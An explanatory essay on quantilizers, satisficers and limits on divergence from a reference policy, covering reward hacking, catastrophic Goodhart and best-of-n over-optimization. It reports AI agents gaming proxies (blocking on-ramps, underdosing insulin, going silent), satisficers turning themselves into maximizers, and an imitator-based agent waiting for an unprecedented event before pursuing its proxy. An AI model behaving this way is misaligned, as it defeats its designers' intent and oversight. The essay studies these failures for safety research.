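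Here the coin makes the average score meet the target, but it doesn't hedge against errors in the scores. If the Anchor bought its reviews, the even draw still has an expected score of 6, but its expected true value is only ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5. Booking the Bistro would also have met the target, and its true value would have been 6. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the true objective unless the measures capture it.

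An easy target may help because many actions can be part of a successful mixture, which leaves the agent free to prefer those that are close to what people do, have predictable results, or don't put it in a position to cause great disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing any of these safety measures, since that could bring back the original problem, and suggest using them to weight a random choice instead. They argue that choosing randomly among adequate actions is itself a useful precaution because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That is plausible if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, as Everitt's bound also requires.

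### Could a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

A satisficer that can change its own program may also reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers an agent that only needs its expected score to reach a certain level. A maximizer in the same position has an expected score at least as high as the satisficer's, unless others penalize it for being a maximizer. Becoming a maximizer is therefore often acceptable to the satisficer, and it may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

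A commenter on Armstrong's post gives an example in which a satisficer's only acceptable action is to become a maximizer. A game show contestant has a target of 9 and starts with a coin toss. A contestant who loses the toss gets a prize of 8. A contestant who wins is offered a prize of 9 and can turn it down for a prize of 10. A satisficer that wins will accept the 9 because it meets the target, so its expected prize before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, so its expected prize is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets the target.

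One reply is that a satisficer could choose its whole strategy in advance. It would then commit to turning down the 9 and would not need to rewrite itself. In this game it would act just like a maximizer, but in easier games, where many strategies reach the target, it could still choose a modest one.

Other commenters object to the definition. Armstrong's satisficer aims for an expected score of 9, so it would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a score of 10¹⁰¹, whose expected score is 10. If the score were instead capped at 9 before taking the average, the same gamble's expected score would be almost zero. With the cap, prizes of 9 and 10 are equally good, so the game-show contestant gains nothing by changing. Armstrong answers that such an agent is already a maximizer of a bounded score. It may go to great lengths to become slightly more certain of its 9, for example by repeatedly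 counting what it has made.

A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no need to become a maximizer, but Armstrong argues that it also has no reason not to, since both options satisfy the threshold. Forbidding the agent to edit its own program may not be enough, because it could build a separate maximizer to do the work, and that machine might keep going after reaching the target.

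How likely a satisficer is to build a maximizer depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it takes the first one it finds, and building a maximizer is an easy plan to find, it may well build one. If it picks at random, with equal probability, from 1,000 acceptable plans and only one of them builds a maximizer, the chance is 0.1%. But if the target is so high that only a maximizer can reach it, as on the game show, every acceptable plan builds one.

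## Does keeping a trained model close to a reference policy give the same protection?

Developers of language models usually start with a *reference policy*, a model that already writes acceptable answers, and shift it towards answers that a reward model scores highly, rather than sampling from a top fraction. The reference policy serves as the base distribution and the reward model as the proxy. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the reference policy can't do much harm even if the proxy is wrong, but whether that is true depends on how they measure closeness.

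### Three methods

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, π(y) the probability under the new policy, and U(y) the proxy score. The most common method subtracts a penalty from the average score:

maximize Σ π(y) U(y) − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken under the new policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical and is measured in nats. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

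To find the best policy, we set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives U(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0. The solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in this way, is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(U(y)/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets training with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and a high score as the evidence.

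A second method replaces KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*, the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y) − 1]².

With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best policy is π(y) = π₀(y) × max{0, (U(y) − λ)/β}. The density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) is zero when the score U(y) is below a cutoff λ and rises linearly above it, whereas under a KL penalty the ratio rises exponentially with the score. If scores span a range of 10 and β is 0.5, the ratio can't exceed 1 + 10/0.5 = 21 under the chi-squared penalty, but it can come close to e²⁰, or about 485 million, under the KL penalty.

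*Best-of-n* draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one, with no further training. An answer y can be kept only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most nπ₀(y), so its density ratio never exceeds n. The average hidden cost is therefore at most nk, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

But best-of-n gets a lower score for the same risk, as it did in the city of a thousand restaurants. Suppose that scores under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a score is also a rank. The best of n draws averages n/(n + 1), while the quantilizer averages 1 − 1/(2n). For n = 10, the two penalties can join the comparison if we choose β so that their largest density ratio is also 10:

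| Policy | Average score | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Guarantee if k = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 2.30 | 9.0 | 0.900 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.02 | 0.933 | 1.80 | 5.7 | 0.883 |
| Best of ten | 0.909 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 0.859 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 1.30 | 4.0 | 0.850 |

The quantilizer comes first because, as its proof showed, it has the highest average score for a given cap on the density ratio. But it looks like the most extreme of the four when judged by KL divergence.

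### What each limit controls

A developer who reports that a trained model is "within 2.3 nats" of the reference policy has limited its KL divergence from that policy but not its density ratio. To see how much protection this limit gives, let c(y) be the hidden cost of an answer y, with mean k and variance s² under the reference policy.

Capping the density ratio w at R limits the average hidden cost to Rk, as in the quantilizer proof. A limit on chi-squared divergence also bounds the hidden cost. Because w averages 1 under the reference policy, the new policy's extra hidden cost equals the average of (w − 1)(c − k) under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(χ² × s²).

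For KL divergence, pick any t > 0 and consider the policy proportional to π₀(y)exp(tc(y)). The KL divergence from π to this policy can't be negative. Written out, that says

KL(π‖π₀) − t × (average of c under π) + ln(average of eᵗᶜ under π₀) ≥ 0,

and rearranging gives the last row below.

| Limit on the policy | Limit on its average hidden cost | What must be finite under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
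| Density ratio at most R | Rk | The mean |
| Chi-squared at most X | k + s√X | The variance |
| KL at most D | [D + ln(average of eᵗᶜ)]/t, for any t > 0 | The average of eᵗᶜ for some t > 0 |

The condition in each row is stricter than the one above it. A distribution of hidden costs can have a finite mean but an infinite variance, or a finite variance but an infinite average of eᵗᶜ for every positive t.

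The differences are large even when everything is finite. A 0.1-quantilizer has a density ratio of at most 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3. Suppose another policy satisfies only one of these limits, and all the hidden cost comes from one rare answer. The average hidden cost under the reference policy is 0.005 in every row.

| Reference probability of the harmful answer | Its hidden cost | Worst average if density ratio ≤ 10 | Worst average if chi-squared ≤ 9 | Worst average if KL ≤ 2.3 |
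|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 | 0.05 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 5 million | 0.05 | 470 | 650,000 |

In the last row, a policy within 2.3 nats of the reference can give the one-in-a-billion answer 13% of the time. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio, so making a very rare answer common increases it by a fairly small amount.

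But if the hidden costs are normally distributed, a limit of 2.3 nats works well, because their average can then rise by at most √(2 × 2.3), or about 2.1, standard deviations.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small.

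The construction adds a little probability to extremely high scores. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². One answer in a trillion then has an error above a million. A policy that raises this to one answer in 100,000 increases the average error by 20, yet diverges from the reference policy by only 0.00015 nats. If true value is light-tailed, a divergence this small can hardly change its average. The policy therefore gets a huge score while its answers are on average no better than the reference policy's.

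Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The trained policy ends up no more useful than the reference policy, which is a failure of usefulness rather than safety. It becomes a failure of safety if the answers with enormous scores are also very harmful, in which case a tiny KL divergence no longer limits the harm.

The result is different if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is also light-tailed and has no upper bound. The average true value of the best penalized policy then grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

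Tails also matter for quantilizers and random satisficers, which both pick at random among answers above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted answers falls back to the reference average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer still limits hidden harm in this case, but with a very small q it gains no true value over the reference.

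To see which case applies in practice, they measured the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 answers written by a Llama chat model, Starling 7B-alpha's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Searching directly for text that would fool this reward model also achieved little. A policy that gave the best text found as its answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference policy, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

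These measurements are of the proxy score, and light-tailed scores don't prove that hidden costs are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that the error and the true value could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out in the score, though they consider this unusual. But a restaurant that poisons its guests and still gets a normal score is an example of this, and quantilizers are meant for such cases. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that it is doubtful to assume the error and the true value are independent.

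A KL limit permits the alarming policies, but the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized score need not be one of them. If the proxy is bounded, the exponential formula caps the density ratio between that policy and the reference, as in the comparison with best-of-ten. The cap may be extremely large when β is small, and training may not reach the optimum, but a bounded reward does rule out infinite scores.

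### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under ordinary behaviour. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. For example, a traffic controller that maximizes average speed can block the on-ramps to a motorway, which speeds up the cars already on it but leaves others stuck on the ramps.

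This definition allows the proxy to be wildly wrong about situations that the base policy rarely reaches. It still yields a bound. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the *occupancy measures* of the two policies, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

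The proof reuses the chi-squared argument. Under the base policy, the standardized proxy minus r times the standardized true reward has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, this difference's average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

Suppose scores are spread evenly. A 0.1-quantilizer then gains 1.56 standard deviations of proxy score and has a chi-squared divergence of 9, so the bound is positive only if the correlation r exceeds 0.85. For a quantilizer that draws from the top half, r need only exceed 0.5.

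A positive bound proves that the true reward has improved, but a negative one doesn't prove that it has fallen. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where the base policy can be improved on both measures but the bound is never positive. In their example with r = ½, an app chooses between a noodle bar (score 1, true value 1) and a grill (score 0, true value −1) on two evenings out of three. On the third evening, only a kiosk is open (score −1, true value 0). The base policy tosses a coin to choose between the noodle bar and the grill.

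The app should always book the noodle bar. This improves the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the bound guarantees only that the reward falls by no more than 0.60, so a designer who insisted on a positive bound would keep tossing the coin. The bound doesn't account for the kiosk being outside the app's control, so it allows for errors that no change of policy could exploit.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on action probabilities with penalties on occupancy in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, so −1.15 is better than −2.28.

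| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

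Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy every time. In insulin dosing, penalizing changes in actions failed to improve on the base policy. The proxy rewarded saving money, so the agent gave slightly lower doses. Each dose was close to normal, but together they led to dangerous glucose levels. A penalty on occupancy takes the glucose levels into account directly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement when actions have lasting effects.

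For a language model that gives a single answer, actions and occupancy are equivalent, so that row compares only KL with chi-squared. The difference of 0.13 is small next to the gain of about 7.7 from using either penalty. The "true" reward in that row is a larger reward model, and choosing the best penalty strength required access to the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

### Over-optimization in best-of-n

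A density ratio of at most n is more reassuring when n is 10 than when it is 10,000. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this systematically by treating one reward function as the true reward and optimizing a simpler imitation of it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the result as a roughly quadratic curve, with true reward rising and then falling as the policy moved away from its starting point.

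Later work explains where the peak comes. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the reward model affects best-of-n only through one curve, Q(u), the average true value of answers whose score has rank u. The expected true value is

Vₙ = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Suppose that true value equals the rank for the bottom 95% of answers, while the top 5% are fakes worth 0. Then Vₙ = [n/(n + 1)] × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This is 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 for n = 4, is below 0.45 from n = 14 onwards, and is 0.07 at n = 50. The peak comes early because even four draws have a 19% chance of including a fake, and any fake outranks all the other answers.

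An incorrect answer can get the highest score even if incorrect answers score lower on average than correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models the outcome as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 6 is about 5,000 times as likely for an incorrect answer as for a correct one, so with enough draws, the highest-scoring answer is nearly always incorrect.

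*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the regret of best-of-N. One term of the bound shrinks as more draws find better answers, and another grows as √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference answers. With ε = 0.01, the growing term is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, up to a constant factor. For some reward model errors, best-of-N does almost as badly as the bound allows, so this growth can occur in practice. Even with the best N, its regret can shrink only as fast as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a rate of ε.

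Their alternative samples from the chi-squared solution by drawing a batch of answers to estimate the cutoff λ, then accepting each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. For a fixed β, more computation doesn't weaken its guarantee. The test used the small model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models, three sets of test questions and N = 8,192. The chi-squared method had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations. With the weakest reward model on the GSM8K school mathematics questions, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N was slightly ahead, at 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant, and Huang and colleagues picked the best β but not the best N.

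Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that this comparison is unfair to best-of-N. They judge a method by its win rate against the reference policy, and by that measure best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal if the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. It still gets worse when N is too large, but they give a modified version that doesn't. Win rate suits chat assistants, where nobody can measure quality on an absolute scale. It is a poor criterion for rare disasters because an answer that deletes a company's database counts as one loss, the same as an answer slightly worse than the reference policy's.

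Another correction penalizes individual answers for looking unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its prediction error on a new answer then serves as a measure of how unfamiliar that answer is. The selector can subtract this measure from the score, or ignore the score and just pick the most familiar answer. Accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was as follows:

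| Questions | Highest score, best N | Highest score, N = 512 | Score minus unfamiliarity, N = 512 | Most familiar answer, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On two of the three sets, the selector did best when it did not use the reward model at all. This reward model was small and evidently poor at these questions, so the result is weak evidence about how a strong one would do.

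A developer can also optimize less by using *soft best-of-n*, which draws n answers and returns answer i with probability proportional to exp(λUᵢ), where Uᵢ is the answer's proxy score. Setting λ = 0 picks an answer at random, and a large λ picks the top scorer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests this method with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, scored by small reward models trained on a larger one's judgements, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. When the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. When higher proxy scores went with lower true reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0. The developer needs a trusted judge only once, to calibrate λ.

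### Randomness or closeness?

All these policies choose at random, but mostly as a by-product of staying close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular long answer with probability one in a billion. A policy that always returns that answer has a density ratio of a billion and a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. But if the reference policy gives a short answer 90% of the time, a policy that always returns that one has a density ratio of only 1.11. A deterministic policy can therefore be close to a reference policy that is nearly deterministic.

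Randomness without closeness gives no protection, as in the case of the 99 booking links that all led to one fraudulent restaurant.

Random sampling is essential when the reference policy spreads its probability over many answers and nobody knows which of them are harmful. The bound applies to the policy the developer deploys. Suppose a trained model gives a particular answer 30% of the time and the reference policy gives it 10% of the time, a density ratio of 3. If the developer then sets the model to always return its most probable answer, and that is this answer, the ratio rises to 10. The increase can be much larger for long answers.

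As before, a developer who knows where the errors are doesn't need to randomize. In the example with 5% fakes, always returning an answer ranked just below the fakes would get 0.95, compared with 0.69 for the best quantilizer and 0.62 for best-of-four.

### Staying close to an imitator

The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues point out that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose careful people never take some action and their imitator takes it once in a million times. The imitator is extremely close to the people, and a policy identical to the imitator is perfectly close to it. But the KL divergence from that policy to the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that the people never take.

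An ideal imitator would make this worse in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues consider a Bayesian imitator that gives every computer program some prior probability, with shorter programs getting more. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts human behaviour well, and change it so that it acts like a person until some event that has never happened before, and pursues the proxy from then on.
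2. The original and the changed program fit all past data equally well, so no amount of past data can tell them apart.
3. If the change takes 20 extra bits to write, the imitator must give the changed program at least 2⁻²⁰ of the weight of the original.
4. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to pursuing the proxy at a total cost of about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues.

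As training data accumulate, the simplest unprecedented event becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A developer could therefore loosen the KL limit only extremely slowly.

Real language models aren't ideal Bayesians, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The language model Mixtral served as the reference policy, and the agent's KL divergence from it was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Once the silence had begun, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to more silence, so most of the divergence occurred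 at the start and very little afterwards.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts. It preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the silence was not simple because it was optimal, as it would be in the theory. But the experiment shows how little a total budget of 10 nats can rule out. A policy can stay within that budget while adopting behaviour that has a probability of only one in 22,000 under the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who responds to a student with repeated silence.

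The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the human that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, the true model of the human is among those kept, and when it is, the imitator never overstates how likely the human is to take an action. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the human.

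The same property would restore a quantilizer's original limit on hidden cost. That limit weakened from k/q to mk/q when an imitator overstated some action's probability by a factor of m, and with a pessimistic imitator m is at most 1. Nobody yet knows how to build a pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a rough substitute, such as a handful of separately trained imitators, in settings where a mistake could be catastrophic.

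## Do the guarantees survive many decisions in a row?

The limit of k/q on a quantilizer's average hidden cost applies to a single draw. But a traveller who stays in the city for ten nights needs ten bookings, and a trading program may make thousands of decisions a day. The limit for a whole series depends on how the agent draws the series and on whether decisions that are harmless separately can do harm together.

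### Ten nights in the city

Suppose local people choose each night's restaurant independently, and the app uses a separate q-quantilizer for each of T nights. The probability of a sequence of bookings is then the product of the separate probabilities, and so is its density ratio:

p(a₁, …, a_T) / γ(a₁, …, a_T) = [p(a₁)/γ(a₁)] × … × [p(a_T)/γ(a_T)] ≤ (1/q)ᵀ.

With q = 0.1 and T = 10, the limit is 10¹⁰, or ten billion. The app always reaches this limit in the city of a thousand equally popular restaurants. A local person has a one in ten billion chance of eating at one of the top 100 restaurants ten nights in a row, and the app makes this happen every time.

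Suppose the top 100 restaurants all serve a fish that contains a little mercury, which is harmless once but makes people ill after ten nights in a row. Locals almost never eat at these restaurants ten nights in a row, so their good health is not evidence that doing so is safe. If the average hidden cost of a local's ten nights is 0.005, the hidden cost of this illness could be as high as 50 million.

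The app can bring the limit for the whole stay back to 10 by drawing less selectively, from the top 79% each night, because 0.79¹⁰ is about 0.1. Its average score per dinner then falls from 0.95 to 0.60, compared with 0.50 for copying local people. For a stay of 100 nights, it would have to draw from the top 98%, and its average score would be 0.51.

### Drawing the whole series at once

The app could instead treat a ten-night itinerary as one action, rank itineraries by total score and draw from the top 10% of those that local people would follow. The density ratio is then at most 10, however long the stay is. The average score is about 0.66 per dinner, higher than the 0.60 from ten cautious draws with the same overall limit.

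This advantage also shrinks as the itinerary gets longer. Good and bad dinners tend to even out over many nights, so the top tenth of random itineraries are only slightly better than the rest. For 100 nights, the average score is about 0.55.

Taylor illustrates the difference with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution is uniform, and q = 0.125. A player who quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. A player who quantilizes the pair draws from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which are an eighth of the possible pairs.

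Suppose all the hidden cost falls on pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64.

| Method | Average total score | Chance of a harmful pair | Hidden cost compared with the base distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.00 | 1 in 64 | 1 |
| Quantilize each game | 1.88 | Certain | 64 times |
| Quantilize the pair | 1.67 | 1 in 8 | 8 times |

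If k is the average hidden cost of a pair under the base distribution, quantilizing separately guarantees 1.875 − 64k and quantilizing jointly guarantees 1.667 − 8k. The joint guarantee is higher when k exceeds about 0.0037.

Joint quantilizing is less practical because the agent has to commit to the whole series of decisions before it starts. To let the traveller react to a bad first dinner, the app would have to rank plans that specify what to do after each possible event. It would also need data on how often local people follow each plan.

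### When hidden costs add up

Separate quantilizing keeps the factor of 1/q if hidden costs are *additive*, meaning that the hidden cost of a series is the sum of a cost for each decision:

c(a₁, …, a_T) = c₁(a₁) + … + c_T(a_T).

Each draw multiplies the average of its own term by at most 1/q, so the average of the sum is also multiplied by at most 1/q. If local people's choices have an average hidden cost of 0.005 per night, their total over ten nights averages 0.05. The app's total over ten nights then averages at most 0.5, and each dinner keeps its earlier guarantee of 0.90.

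Under this assumption, the app may not need to randomize at all. Over 100 nights, it could book each of the top 100 restaurants once. The hidden costs of all thousand restaurants add up to at most 5, so the traveller would lose at most 5 over the stay, or 0.05 per night. This rota guarantees that limit, whereas the quantilizer meets it only on average. The guarantee depends on the hidden costs staying fixed, though. If someone could read the rota and arrange a bad dinner each night at the next restaurant on it, the rota would guarantee nothing, while a new random draw each night would still protect the traveller on average.

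Taylor warns that additivity can be a very bad assumption and gives an example from stock trading. Every minute, a program buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, then runs the file as a program once it has a million digits. If the trades happen to encode a dangerous AI, the result is a disaster, even though every trade was ordinary.

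No single trade has a density ratio above 2, so under the additive assumption the trades are at most twice as harmful as random ones. But the density ratio of the whole file can reach 2 to the power of a million, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

Taylor doesn't expect quantilizing each trade separately to produce such a file. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks each trade by its own profit would make the more profitable trade every minute, and a record of those trades is very unlikely to be a working program. The danger comes from an agent that chooses its trades for their combined effect, and such an agent would pass any test applied to one trade at a time.

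Taylor leaves open whether a condition between the two extremes would allow each decision to be quantilized separately and still rule out the trading disaster. One possible condition is that each harm depends on at most m decisions. Any m independent draws have a joint density ratio of at most (1/q)ᵐ, so the average hidden harm grows by at most that factor, however long the series is. For example, if the only hidden harms are bad interactions between pairs of medicines, a 0.1-quantilizer could multiply the average harm by at most 100. The designer would still need a reason to believe that larger combinations are safe.

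### Quantilal control

Drawing separately for each decision also fails to account for how one decision changes the options for the next. The standard model of such problems is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step, the agent is in one of several states and picks an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a reward, and each step's reward counts λ times as much as the one before, where λ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent usually looks for the policy with the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

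Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, and a companion post, extends quantilizing to these processes. The reward R(s) of a situation s is the proxy, and each situation also has an unknown hidden cost that is never negative. A trusted reference policy σ takes the place of the base distribution, and its average hidden cost is at most k. Let Z_π(s) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends in situation s. By the same argument as for a single draw, the policy guarantees

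Σₛ Z_π(s) R(s) − k × maxₛ [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)].

A *quantilal policy* is one with the highest guarantee. The density ratio now compares how much time two policies spend in each situation, instead of how often they take each action.

Suppose that each evening the app books fish, with a score of 1, or pasta, with a score of 0, and that local people choose between them by tossing a coin. Eating fish twice in a row may be unhealthy, so the model has three situations: pasta, fish after pasta, and fish after fish. Over a long stay, local people spend 50%, 25% and 25% of their evenings in them. With k = 0.2, the guarantees per evening are as follows:

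| Policy | Average score | Largest ratio of time spent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy local people | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Always fish | 1.00 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Fish after pasta, a coin toss after fish | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

The third policy is quantilal. A 0.5-quantilizer that considered each dinner separately would always book fish. Its calculated limit on the hidden cost would be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, but the true limit is 0.8, because local people follow one fish dinner with another on only a quarter of evenings, and the app would book this on nearly all of them.

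A quantilal policy usually can't follow a simple rule such as "draw from the top fraction", because the agent can't freely choose how much time to spend in each situation. But Kosoy shows that there is a quantilal policy that depends only on the current situation. This policy may have to randomize, whereas an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current situation and doesn't randomize. Which policies are quantilal can also depend on where the agent starts, because the starting point affects how much time the reference policy spends in each situation.

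To find a quantilal policy, Kosoy uses a *linear program*, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. Its unknowns are the guarantee V and, for each situation s and action a, the share φ(s, a) of discounted time in which the agent is in s and takes a. The method has four steps:

1. Require the shares to be nonnegative, to add up to 1, and to be zero in any situation that the reference policy never reaches.
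2. Require the time spent in each situation to match the time that flows into it from the start and from other situations.
3. Make V as large as possible, subject to V ≤ Σₜ R(t)φ(t) − kφ(s)/Z_σ(s) for every remaining situation s, where φ(s) is the total share of time in s.
4. In each situation s, take action a with probability φ(s, a)/φ(s).

Each inequality in the third step covers the case in which all the hidden cost falls on one situation. Checking these cases is enough, because any other way of spreading the cost is a mixture of them. Computers can solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, which means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

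The method still assumes additive costs, since the hidden cost at each step depends only on the current situation. A designer who suspects that some history matters can include it in the situation, as the fish example does with the previous dinner. But this quickly becomes impractical. In Taylor's trading example, the situation would have to include the whole file, and there are far too many possible files for even a polynomial-time method. The agent also has to know the transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action leads from one situation to another.

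### Not knowing what an action leads to

In a *robust MDP*, the agent need not know these probabilities. It considers a set of possible values for them and picks the policy with the best worst case. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build the set from past observations so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With at least that confidence, the policy does no worse than its worst-case value.

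Whether the agent should randomize depends on how the unknown probabilities are connected. Suppose a traveller can wait for a shuttle bus on the left road or the right road. On each road, a shuttle comes with a probability between 30% and 70%. The traveller gets a dinner worth 1 if they catch a shuttle and no dinner otherwise.

| Policy | One shuttle, which takes exactly one of the roads | Two shuttles, with unrelated probabilities |
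|---|---|---|
| Wait on the left | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wait on the right | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With one shuttle, a low probability on the left means a high one on the right, so a coin toss is worth 0.5 whatever the probabilities are. With two shuttles, both probabilities could be 30%, in which case the coin toss doesn't help.

The second column is an example of an *(s, a)-rectangular* set, in which the worst case can combine any permitted probabilities for one action with any permitted probabilities for another. Let W(a, P) be the value of taking action a and then continuing, if the transition probabilities are P. The worst case for a lottery is then

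min over P of Σₐ π(a) W(a, P) = Σₐ π(a) × [min over P of W(a, P)].

This is a weighted average of separate worst cases, as it was for the restaurant owner who placed the chef after seeing the booking, so a lottery does no better than the best single action. With the two shuttles, nobody moves after the draw, but the worst case for one road does not limit the worst case for the other.

The first column is an example of an *s-rectangular* set, in which the probabilities for different actions can be linked within a situation but not across situations. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) states that if the set for each situation is convex, a policy that depends only on the current situation is again enough, though it may have to randomize.

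*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that if d independent numbers describe what is unknown in a situation, the agent never needs to randomize among more than d + 1 actions there. In the single-shuttle example, one number is unknown, so randomizing between two roads would be enough even if the traveller had a hundred to choose from.

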